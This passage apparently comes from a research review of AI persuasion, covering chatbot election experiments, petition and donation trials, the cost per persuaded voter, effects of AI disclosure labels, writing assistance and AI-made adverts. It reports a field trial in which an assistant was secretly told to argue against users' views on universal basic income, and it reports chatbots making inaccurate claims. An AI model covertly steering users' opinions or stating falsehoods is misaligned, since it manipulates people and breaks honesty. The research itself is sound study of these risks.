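Hause Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring votes than studies that use policy scales. In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, they had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About two months before the 2024 US election, according to Waldron, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade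 voters*, add that the effect also reached double figures in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Opinions of Harris and Trump were probably more settled than opinions on the ballot measure, which would leave less room for persuasion.

Because the chatbots argued for both sides, these experiments allow a comparison of each side's influence. If both US campaigns had used the same chatbots on equal numbers of opponents, the Harris campaign would have produced about 72 per cent of the total movement. The reason is unclear. Trump supporters may have been easier to move, or the model may have had better material for Harris. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

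Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Chatbots tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Participants had to enter their name and email address on a petition page to count as having signed. Compared with a non-political chat, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

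The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies reached 23.7 points. With so few data points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 in the first study and 0.7 in the second to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link is still possible. But in both studies, participants' reports of how much they had learned tracked attitude change closely and did not track signing at all.

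The gains in petition signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't. This is encouraging for membership charities and campaign groups, which often have lists of sympathisers who have never acted on their support. An organisation trying to win over opponents would need different messages and could expect fewer signatures. Signing a petition is also easy, particularly for someone already being paid to take a survey.

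In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 or professional canvassers could better persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. In the petition experiments, which covered eight causes and used older models, chatbots raised donations by only about 5 per cent of the bonus. The 21-pence increase may therefore be partly due to the charity's fame and to a prompt written for fundraising, which told the model to explain what a donation achieves. Canvassers might also do better in person than by typing.

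### How long the effects last

Large immediate effects are common in these experiments. In the survey part of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, one open conversation moved attitudes to universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. Much of the effect usually disappears within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment.

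In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 contest again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. Four and a half months after the fundraising test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

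How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A charity keeps the money it has received, and a campaign can hold its conversations in the last fortnight before polling day. A company trying to repair its reputation, or a government that needs public support for years, would have to keep persuading people. That favours anyone with regular access to the same people, including the suppliers, although we can't tell from a single conversation whether the effects of repeated ones add up.

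It may also be easier to make people less confident in their views than more confident. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which tried either to strengthen or to weaken their existing views. It reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but did not increase it. If this holds more widely, AI conversation is more useful for attacking a popular position, as a challenger or covert operator might, than for defending one.

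### Cost per persuaded voter

Campaigns already have ways to persuade people, so chatbots should be compared with what campaigns would otherwise buy. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for an advert. A fault had left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers took that advert figure from an earlier experiment, which they reweighted to match the new participants. Participants also spent longer with the chatbot, which typically wrote more than 600 words.

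Those figures describe people who had agreed to watch or chat. To include the cost of reaching them, Chen and colleagues had calculated a cost per persuaded voter in their 2025 framework paper, when chatbots and adverts were about equally persuasive. They divided the cost of one contact by the chance that it changes a person's mind.

For adverts, they assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. In their survey, an advocacy video still had an effect of about 5 points after a month. They assumed that only 1 per cent of this effect would remain in real life, where people ignore adverts. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded in 2,000, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

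The estimate for chatbots used the same 5 points with no reduction, so one conversation in 20 changes a mind. A conversation cost $3.68 through unpaid recruitment on Meta's platforms, $2.64 when people were offered a dollar to take part, and $2.39 on Prolific, a site that pays people to join studies. Multiplying by 20 gives a cost per changed mind of about $74, $53 and $48.

The chatbots look cheaper only because the two calculations adjust so differently for real life. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest estimate in their survey of experts, and the median was 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, an advert persuades seven people in 1,000 and costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would be cheaper than adverts only if less than about 2 per cent of the advert's survey effect survived in real life. If the newer models have one and a half times the effect of an advert, and that effect fades at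 the same rate, the chatbots' cost falls to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter, which is still more than the advert's $7.

Chatbot campaigns are also harder to expand. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes if all of them took part. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their paid Meta advert to half of American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people, yielding 21,000 votes on the 1 per cent assumption and nearly 300,000 on the experts' median. On these numbers, a large campaign that can buy television and video advertising has little reason to switch to chatbots. A group with a few thousand willing supporters and no advertising budget has more to gain, because it doesn't have to pay to start the conversations.

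### Who can get the advantage

A small Llama model matched GPT-4o, which suggests that persuasive AI won't be limited to the rich, although the scoring model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Training the scoring model also required 56,283 conversations with real people, which would cost about $135,000 at Prolific's $2.39 each. A state agency or a national campaign could afford that, but a residents' group could not. If someone publishes a tuned model and an open scoring model to go with it, nobody else will have to pay for those conversations.

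Most small actors don't need to tune a model, because a commercial one with a good prompt is already persuasive. In the 2026 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by about 19 points and Grok 4 by about 12, so choosing the right product can matter more than tuning a small model. The suppliers also did little to prevent this use, and the chatbots argued the assigned side in almost every conversation. Tuning a small model is most useful to an actor that can't rely on a commercial one, such as a covert operator whose account a supplier might close.

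Large organisations are more likely to get models that others can't. The 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o shows how much a developer's post-training can add. A supplier could keep a more persuasive version for itself or sell it to only a few customers.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is the harder problem for everyone except the suppliers, whose users start the conversations themselves. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar to people who would talk to their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them wrote at least two messages.

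## Experiments on who is speaking and whether AI use is disclosed

The persuaders in those experiments were mostly strangers with no reputation to protect. A campaign, newspaper or company puts its name on its messages and needs people to keep listening. If it uses AI, it could persuade people on an issue and still lose some of their goodwill.

### Campaigns that send a chatbot

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held the opposing view and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform people or to change their minds. Participants then rated their reactions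 on seven-point scales.

People rated the outreach as less acceptable when it used a chatbot, by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in Britain. They also rated the organisations responsible lower, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Trying to persuade people had a separate effect of similar size, lowering acceptability by 0.50 and 0.57 points and ratings of the organisations by about 0.4. The two effects seem to have different causes. Persuasion increased people's feeling that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in Britain, while AI increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27. AI had a larger effect than persuasion on people saying that campaigns should not operate this way.

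The penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade did not make each other worse, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the US the combined penalty was roughly the sum of the two, and in Britain the AI penalty was smaller on several measures when the campaign was trying to persuade. A civic group that offers neutral information through a chatbot may therefore lose at least as much goodwill for using AI as a party that argues through one.

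Participants read a description rather than having the conversation, so the experiment could measure their view of the sender and the practice, but not any change in their attitudes to the issue itself. They were about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a person, although willingness was low for both, so a campaign that only counts replies could miss the damage to its reputation. In Britain, a chatbot had some advantage with people who usually avoid political conversations. The penalties may be smaller when an organisation writes to its own supporters, since every campaign in the experiment opposed the participant's side on an issue they cared about.

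### Labels and the persuasive effect

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured attitude change directly. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Adding the AI label changed that by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points compared with no label. The label could still have reduced the effect by up to about 1.7 points, or nearly a fifth, but probably not by more.

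The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and the word "expert" may have made the AI seem more credible. Older participants did respond about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

In some settings people prefer an AI source. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,116 people, who read an argument against their own position on a subject such as universal healthcare. Within each experiment the text was the same, but some participants believed it came from an AI model and others that it came from a person or group. Participants thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them, even when the alternative was an expert. They were also more receptive to the argument when they thought it came from an AI than from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. In the advocacy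 group experiment, those who thought the source was an AI felt warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 among those who thought it was the advocacy group. The evidence that participants' own attitudes changed is preliminary. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala said that the research does not depend on whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation.

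These three results are compatible because judging a sender is different from judging an argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked what people thought of an organisation that chose to have a machine speak for it. Gallegos and colleagues asked whether people supported a policy after reading the case for it. In the Stanford experiments, the AI was the source, with no campaign behind it, and was often compared with someone who had an obvious stake in the matter. A landlord could find a tenants' union's AI-written case for rent control convincing and still resent the union for not sending a person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment with the same split. When people learned that an AI had written some advice, they rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

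The separation isn't complete, because distrust of a source can also make its arguments less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points if they believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Contrary to the Stanford results, participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this seemed to explain much of the difference.

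The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were also the hardest to persuade, removing them exaggerated the advantage of the human label. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues had a very similar design but covered conspiracy theories of all kinds, and it found no difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is involved, and that they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

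*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic policy when researchers first warned people that its training data favoured the opposing party. Such warnings give rivals an easy way to reduce the influence of a chatbot, and of the supplier that runs it, without answering its arguments.

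### Publishers, brands and influencers

News publishers usually lose a little credibility when they label news as AI-generated. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that people rated news as slightly less credible when it had an AI label rather than a human one. The difference was larger when a human had written the article, so poor AI writing can't be the main cause. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, suggest that readers assume AI did all the work. In their experiments, the label made even true headlines written by people seem less accurate.

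Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a test in which ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added AI disclosures to real stories and surveyed readers. The disclosure made 42 per cent of respondents less likely to trust the story and 30 per cent more likely. Respondents had chosen to fill in a survey about AI, and many probably felt strongly about the subject. The effects were smaller in two controlled experiments with a broader sample of Americans. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly reduced trust in the news organisation. Disclosing its use for drafting or summarising had no statistically clear effect, and disclosing its use for translation had almost none.

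Readers who used AI at least weekly reacted better to the newsroom disclosures, but people under 35 reacted worse than older readers, so it is hard to say whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more familiar.

Researchers disagree about how much a publisher should explain about its use of AI. In one of the Trusting News experiments, labels that described how and why journalists had used AI, and who had checked the result, inspired more confidence than a bare statement that AI was used. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions but one-line disclosures did not. That study had only 40 participants, so the Trusting News result is probably the better guide. Even the one-line disclosure in Prajod's study led people to check sources more, which benefits readers even if it is awkward for the publisher.

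Many labels have little effect because people don't notice them. In the Trusting News translation test, only 26 per cent of people noticed a label that appeared when they hovered over an icon. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

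MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on a June 2026 paper by Patil and Rice, who analysed eight studies, including data from Meta. Disclosing AI use reduced the share of people who clicked on brands' adverts by 2.23 percentage points. An advert with a 10 per cent click rate would lose about a fifth of its clicks, and one with a 4 per cent rate would lose more than half. People took the disclosure as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was also poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advert stressed the efficiency of machines, so a small craft business may lose more than a software company.

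There is less evidence on influencers. The Stanford experiment compared an influencer with an AI model as the source of a message about vaccination, and people were more receptive to the AI. The experiment did not test how followers react when an influencer they like admits to using AI.

The outcomes in the table are on different scales, so the numbers can't rank the senders precisely.

| Sender | Study | What differed | Result |
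|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaign | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Chatbot instead of a human campaigner | View of the organisation 0.48 to 0.55 points worse on a seven-point scale; willingness to talk unchanged |
| Policy advocate with no named organisation | Gallegos and colleagues | "Expert AI" label instead of no label | No detectable change in a 9.74-point persuasive effect |
| Health chatbot | Ballot and colleagues | AI label instead of a human label | Fall in conspiracy belief 5.9 points smaller |
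| Newsrooms, own readers | Trusting News | Disclosure on a real story | 42% trusted the story less, 30% more |
| News outlet | Adena and colleagues | AI image, with or without a label, instead of a photograph | Little change in newsletter demand |
| Advertisers | MediaCat | AI disclosure on an advert | Click-through 2.23 percentage points lower |
| Influencer | Lu and colleagues | Message credited to AI instead of an influencer | People more receptive to the AI |

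### Does AI help weaker persuaders catch up?

Undisclosed AI use can also change how skilled people seem. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write short opinion pieces on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version of each piece based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version but did so only 23 per cent of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

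About 10,000 other people then rated the pieces without knowing that AI might be involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative, 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident. They were also much more likely to think the writer was well educated and a native English speaker. This could greatly help citizens whose letters officials would otherwise take less seriously.

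AI raised perceived confidence most for people whose own writing had seemed least confident. Those at the 10th percentile appeared 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because a few harsh raters can put an ordinary piece near the bottom. But the spread in perceived confidence also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 24.1 points to 20.5.

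The changes affected what readers did and believed. In a game with real money, 802 readers each had 20 pence and could pass some to a writer, trusting the writer to return a share. They passed 1.56 pence more when the piece was AI-assisted. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted pieces shifted opinion by 1.41 points more than people's own writing. The gain was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this little. Since AI made the biggest difference to how weak writers came across, they probably gained the most persuasive power.

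Writers also lost some control over what they seemed to believe. The AI versions made them look 4.5 points more extreme, which most said they didn't want. Warning them about this did not make them edit more. The researchers cut the exaggeration by more than half by choosing AI drafts that stayed closer to each writer's own position. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version then fell from 59 to 49 per cent, so suppliers have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

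Studies of other written tasks had similar results. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, 1,174 adults worked on a business problem, and AI helped those with less education substantially more. Shin and Kim studied consumers' complaints to American financial firms. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), 42.9 per cent of complaints written with AI had a favourable outcome, compared with 36.4 per cent of the rest. But the consumers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have had stronger cases or been more persistent.

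The results are different for speaking. Roldán-Monés (*When GenAI increases inequality*, 2024) ran a debating contest for 142 Spanish university students in March and April 2023. After a first round without AI, half of them had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare. Independent judges scored recordings of the debates. Among students in the top half after the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2 per cent higher than those without, while in the bottom half it made no difference. Students on merit scholarships also gained far more than the others.

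Roldán-Monés argues that a weak writer can copy a good answer, whereas a debater has to pick out the useful material and adapt it when an opponent replies. The students used an early model that fewer than half of them had tried before, so a current model might help the weaker students more. But even elite debaters gained little from AI coaching in the 2026 contest, so a better model may not make people much better at arguing on their own.

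In text, people can let AI argue for them. The model beat elite debaters and ordinary people alike, so two people who pasted in its replies should do about equally well. Something similar has already worked in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, where people in heated political chats could send, edit or ignore messages suggested by an AI, and their conversations improved. AI therefore seems to narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled persuaders where they can send its words directly, and may widen it in meetings, interviews and debates. That favours citizens who write to a regulator more than those who have to speak at its hearing.

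### Who pays for disclosure

The writers in the Röttger experiments gained trust because readers didn't know AI was involved. A named organisation that discloses its AI use gives up some of that benefit and may also damage the reputation it needs for its next message. For an anonymous account, the Gallegos result suggests that even an accurate AI label would leave most of the persuasive effect intact.

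A good reputation may also reduce the penalty. The Trusting News experiment that found a clear loss of trust used an invented news organisation, while the one that found no clear loss used USA Today and Swiss Info. The second also tested milder uses of AI and linked to each outlet's AI policy, so the outlets' names may not explain the difference. A familiar name can outweigh better writing. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when no source was shown, but preferred the agency's messages when they knew who had written them.

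AI labels may even help people who spread false claims. The Debrief reports an experiment on social media posts about science in which an AI label made false posts seem more credible and true posts less credible.

Reputable senders risk losing more trust by hiding AI use than by disclosing it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, naming AI in the byline had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing hidden AI use later damaged the credibility of both the article and its source. Suppose a newspaper loses 1 unit of trust if it discloses AI use and 5 if it is caught hiding it. Hiding is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below one in five, and a newspaper with many staff and attentive rivals may well face a higher chance than that. A covert operator who can abandon an account loses almost nothing from exposure, so hiding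 is the better choice however likely exposure is. A rule that requires labels will therefore mostly constrain senders with a reputation to protect, unless platforms can detect undeclared AI content.

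## Field experiments with advertisers, campaigns, influencers and publishers

In field experiments, unlike survey experiments, people decide what to ask a chatbot, whom to follow and which adverts to click, so the results also reflect how often a message reaches them.

### A chatbot that argued covertly

For the trial in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose assistant similar to ChatGPT or Claude. In the summer of 2026 they invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant and were paid for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

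For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was discussing something related, like jobs, money or taxes. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

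The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. The researchers also estimated how people would have voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the estimated vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Few conversations gave the assistant a chance to mention basic income. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of them, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent. Other political subjects would have been harder to raise, since immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and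 suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, basic income had been mentioned in at least one conversation for 60 per cent of the covert group.

Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If these additional people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the observed effect. The covert message was also much weaker, typically with 54 words about basic income inside an answer to another question, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

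Repetition did not seem to make up for this. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, although the researchers picked out this group afterwards and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

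Users in the covert group rated the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it just as much during the trial. A supplier that tried covert persuasion would risk losing customers to change users' opinions slightly.

The trial covers one persuader and one issue, on which few Americans have firm views. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which probably gave the models more chances to persuade them than normal use would. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not post-train the models to be more persuasive. A real supplier could slant answers on many subjects for years. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Their attitudes became 0.17 standard deviations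 more favourable than those of people who used a balanced assistant, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Persuasion therefore worked much better when people were certain to discuss the subject.

### AI-made adverts

Online companies routinely run randomised tests on their customers, so studies of advertising have much larger samples. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven trials at a large international shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of them.

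| Use of generative AI | Previous practice | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, often short or missing | +2.1% |
| Phone notifications | Messages written by staff | +1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |
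| Titles for Google adverts | Titles written by sellers | −4.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The gains were largest where AI supplied something that was missing. In a separate comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human staff, so most of its 16.3 per cent gain came from customers getting any answer at all. AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5 per cent for products with fewer than 50 words of text, but had no clear effect for products with more.

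The notification trial is the closest to a test of persuasive copy. It included 13.7 million people, and the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, while staff wrote about 2,000. Clicks rose by 3.1 per cent and orders by about 2.8 per cent. These figures probably understate the effect of the AI messages, because only about 40 per cent of the AI group received one. The retailer saved little on writing, since the work had previously taken one or two employees only a few hours a month. AI-written titles for Google adverts got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model left out keywords that shoppers look for, which a model trained for the task might have kept.

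*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) examines images in adverts that the company Taboola places on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for making pictures and captions. Advertisers may have used the tool mainly for campaigns that were already doing well, so the researchers looked at 4,633 "sibling" adverts. Siblings shared an advertiser, day, campaign and landing page, but some had AI images and others had human-made ones. When the researchers compared each advert only with its own siblings, AI images did about as well as human-made ones, with a margin of error from about 13 per cent fewer clicks to 6 per cent more. Overall, adverts with AI images had a higher click rate, 0.76 per cent of views compared with 0.65 per cent, but those totals mix different campaigns.

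The result depended on how artificial an image looked to the five online workers who rated it. AI images got about a third more clicks than human-made ones among images that looked definitely human-made, but about a fifth fewer among images that looked definitely AI-made. The researchers didn't randomly assign how artificial the images looked, so the convincing AI images may have just been better pictures. The tool used an old image model, but in a 2026 presentation of *AI in disguise*, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues report that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look. The original study found no clear effect on purchases.

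People may say they like AI adverts more than their clicks suggest. In an experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred AI-written adverts to human-written ones even when they could tell that AI had written them.

Meta tested whether training on past clicks would improve an AI copywriter. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. All of them could use AI to reword their adverts, but half got a model that Meta had post-trained on the results of past adverts. These adverts were identical except for their text, so the model could learn which wording had attracted more clicks. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. The trial didn't compare AI with human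 writers, and Meta's own staff ran it, but it shows the value of data that an advertising platform collects in its normal business. An outside group would have to pay to collect similar data.

### Testing many versions

Cheap generation also lets advertisers try many versions and keep the best. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports a live test of 50 marketing messages, some written by people and others refined by AI from human drafts. The best six were all AI-refined, and the top one got 45.1 per cent more engagement than the best human message. Luck usually accounts for part of the winner's lead in a large test, so the real difference may be smaller.

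Tests like this need a large audience. If 2 per cent of people click, as with the retailer's notifications, an advertiser needs about 80,000 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. For 50 versions, that is 4 million people. Adaptive testing, which stops showing weak versions early, needs fewer people, but a shop with 5,000 customers still can't test much. It can generate as many messages as a national retailer but has to guess which is best, or leave the choice to a platform. Meta's tool accepts up to five versions of an advert and shows the ones that perform well more often.

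### Small and large sellers

Taboola's small and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones did. Arbitrage advertisers, which buy adverts to bring people to pages of more profitable adverts, got fewer clicks when they used AI images. Exner and colleagues think these companies had already refined their human-made adverts. According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, more successful or active advertisers were no more likely than others to adopt the AI tool.

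The other trials add little evidence about who gains most. At the shopping site, smaller and newer sellers often appeared to gain more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tools like Meta's could help small businesses without marketing expertise, but their main analysis does not compare small advertisers with large ones.

None of these studies shows what happens once every seller uses the tools well. Only about 6 per cent of advertisers, for instance, tried Taboola's tool in the first five weeks after its launch. Some early gains may also come from novelty. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Kumar and Kapoor, who researched personalised AI video adverts, warn that people may click less as such adverts become common.

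Even if small sellers gain more, their market share may hardly change. Suppose small sellers with no customer service staff make 10 per cent of sales, and large sellers with staff make the rest. In the shopping site's trials, a chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent where there had been no service, and adding AI to human staff raised them by about 11.5 per cent, though the second figure is uncertain. If both groups gained at those rates, the small sellers' share would rise only from 10 to 10.4 per cent.

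### Campaigns and real voters

There appears to be no published randomised trial in which a campaign used AI to canvass real voters by text or phone. The closest evidence is the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers, but its participants had signed up for a study. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot experiment on research into door-to-door canvassing, but they too recruited people from a survey site.

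A trial that measured the effect on everyone a campaign contacts would need to be very large. If 1 per cent of voters reply to an AI text, and a conversation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, the average effect across the contact list is 0.1 points. Researchers would need about 4 million voters in each group to detect that reliably. They could run a smaller, cheaper trial by waiting for people to reply and then randomly giving them either a persuasive conversation or one about something else. Detecting the same 10-point effect would then take about 400 people per group, and a campaign could find them by texting about 80,000 voters. The campaign would also have to survey them afterwards, because official records show who voted but not for whom.

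Past campaign research gives little reason to expect large effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 49 field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, who found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects. AI might do better than human callers and canvassers, but it would face the same voters, who have often made up their minds or don't want to talk.

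### Political content from social media creators

Chmel and colleagues tested whether creators persuade their followers. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, in August 2024, randomly assigned some of them to receive recommendations for five social media creators. One group got progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. Another got progressive creators who rarely did, but had each made around ten videos on policy issues. A third got creators who avoided politics almost entirely. Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on what people watched, so the main results cover participants who could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators. By December, these participants had watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

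People who followed either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left on policy compared with the non-political group. Part of this gap arose because the non-political group moved to the right. The researchers think this happened because that group was spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was common there. But following progressive creators raised donations to liberal rather than conservative causes by about 10 percentage points, even compared with people who had received no recommendations. Followers of the mostly political creators were several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither group became more likely to vote or protest.

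The creators who rarely discussed politics changed policy views about as much as the political ones. Since they made far fewer political videos, each of those videos probably had a much larger effect. Participants found these creators more informative and trustworthy, and effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed. Similar messages sent to another group by email and text generally had smaller effects.

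This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a bond with the audience helps creators persuade. The researchers did not randomly assign how connected people felt, and some people may have grown fonder of a creator because they liked the creator's politics. A text message also takes less of a person's attention than a video. Chmel and colleagues think creators influence their normal followers more, because those people chose to follow them. But many of them already agree with the creator, and the trial's effects appeared larger among people whose views the content challenged.

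Chmel and colleagues report that a shorter trial, by contrast, found no change in students' attitudes after a month (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*). A bond with an influencer may therefore take longer than that to form.

All the creators in the main trial were human. Generative AI could help them post more, which might suit those who persuade by posting a lot of political content. It would do less for those who persuade by raising politics rarely, and posting about it more often could make their audiences trust them less. Someone starting with an AI-generated persona would also need to find an audience. The researchers offered participants up to $180 each to watch unfamiliar creators, whereas established influencers already have followers who watch for free.

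### A newspaper and the fear of AI fakes

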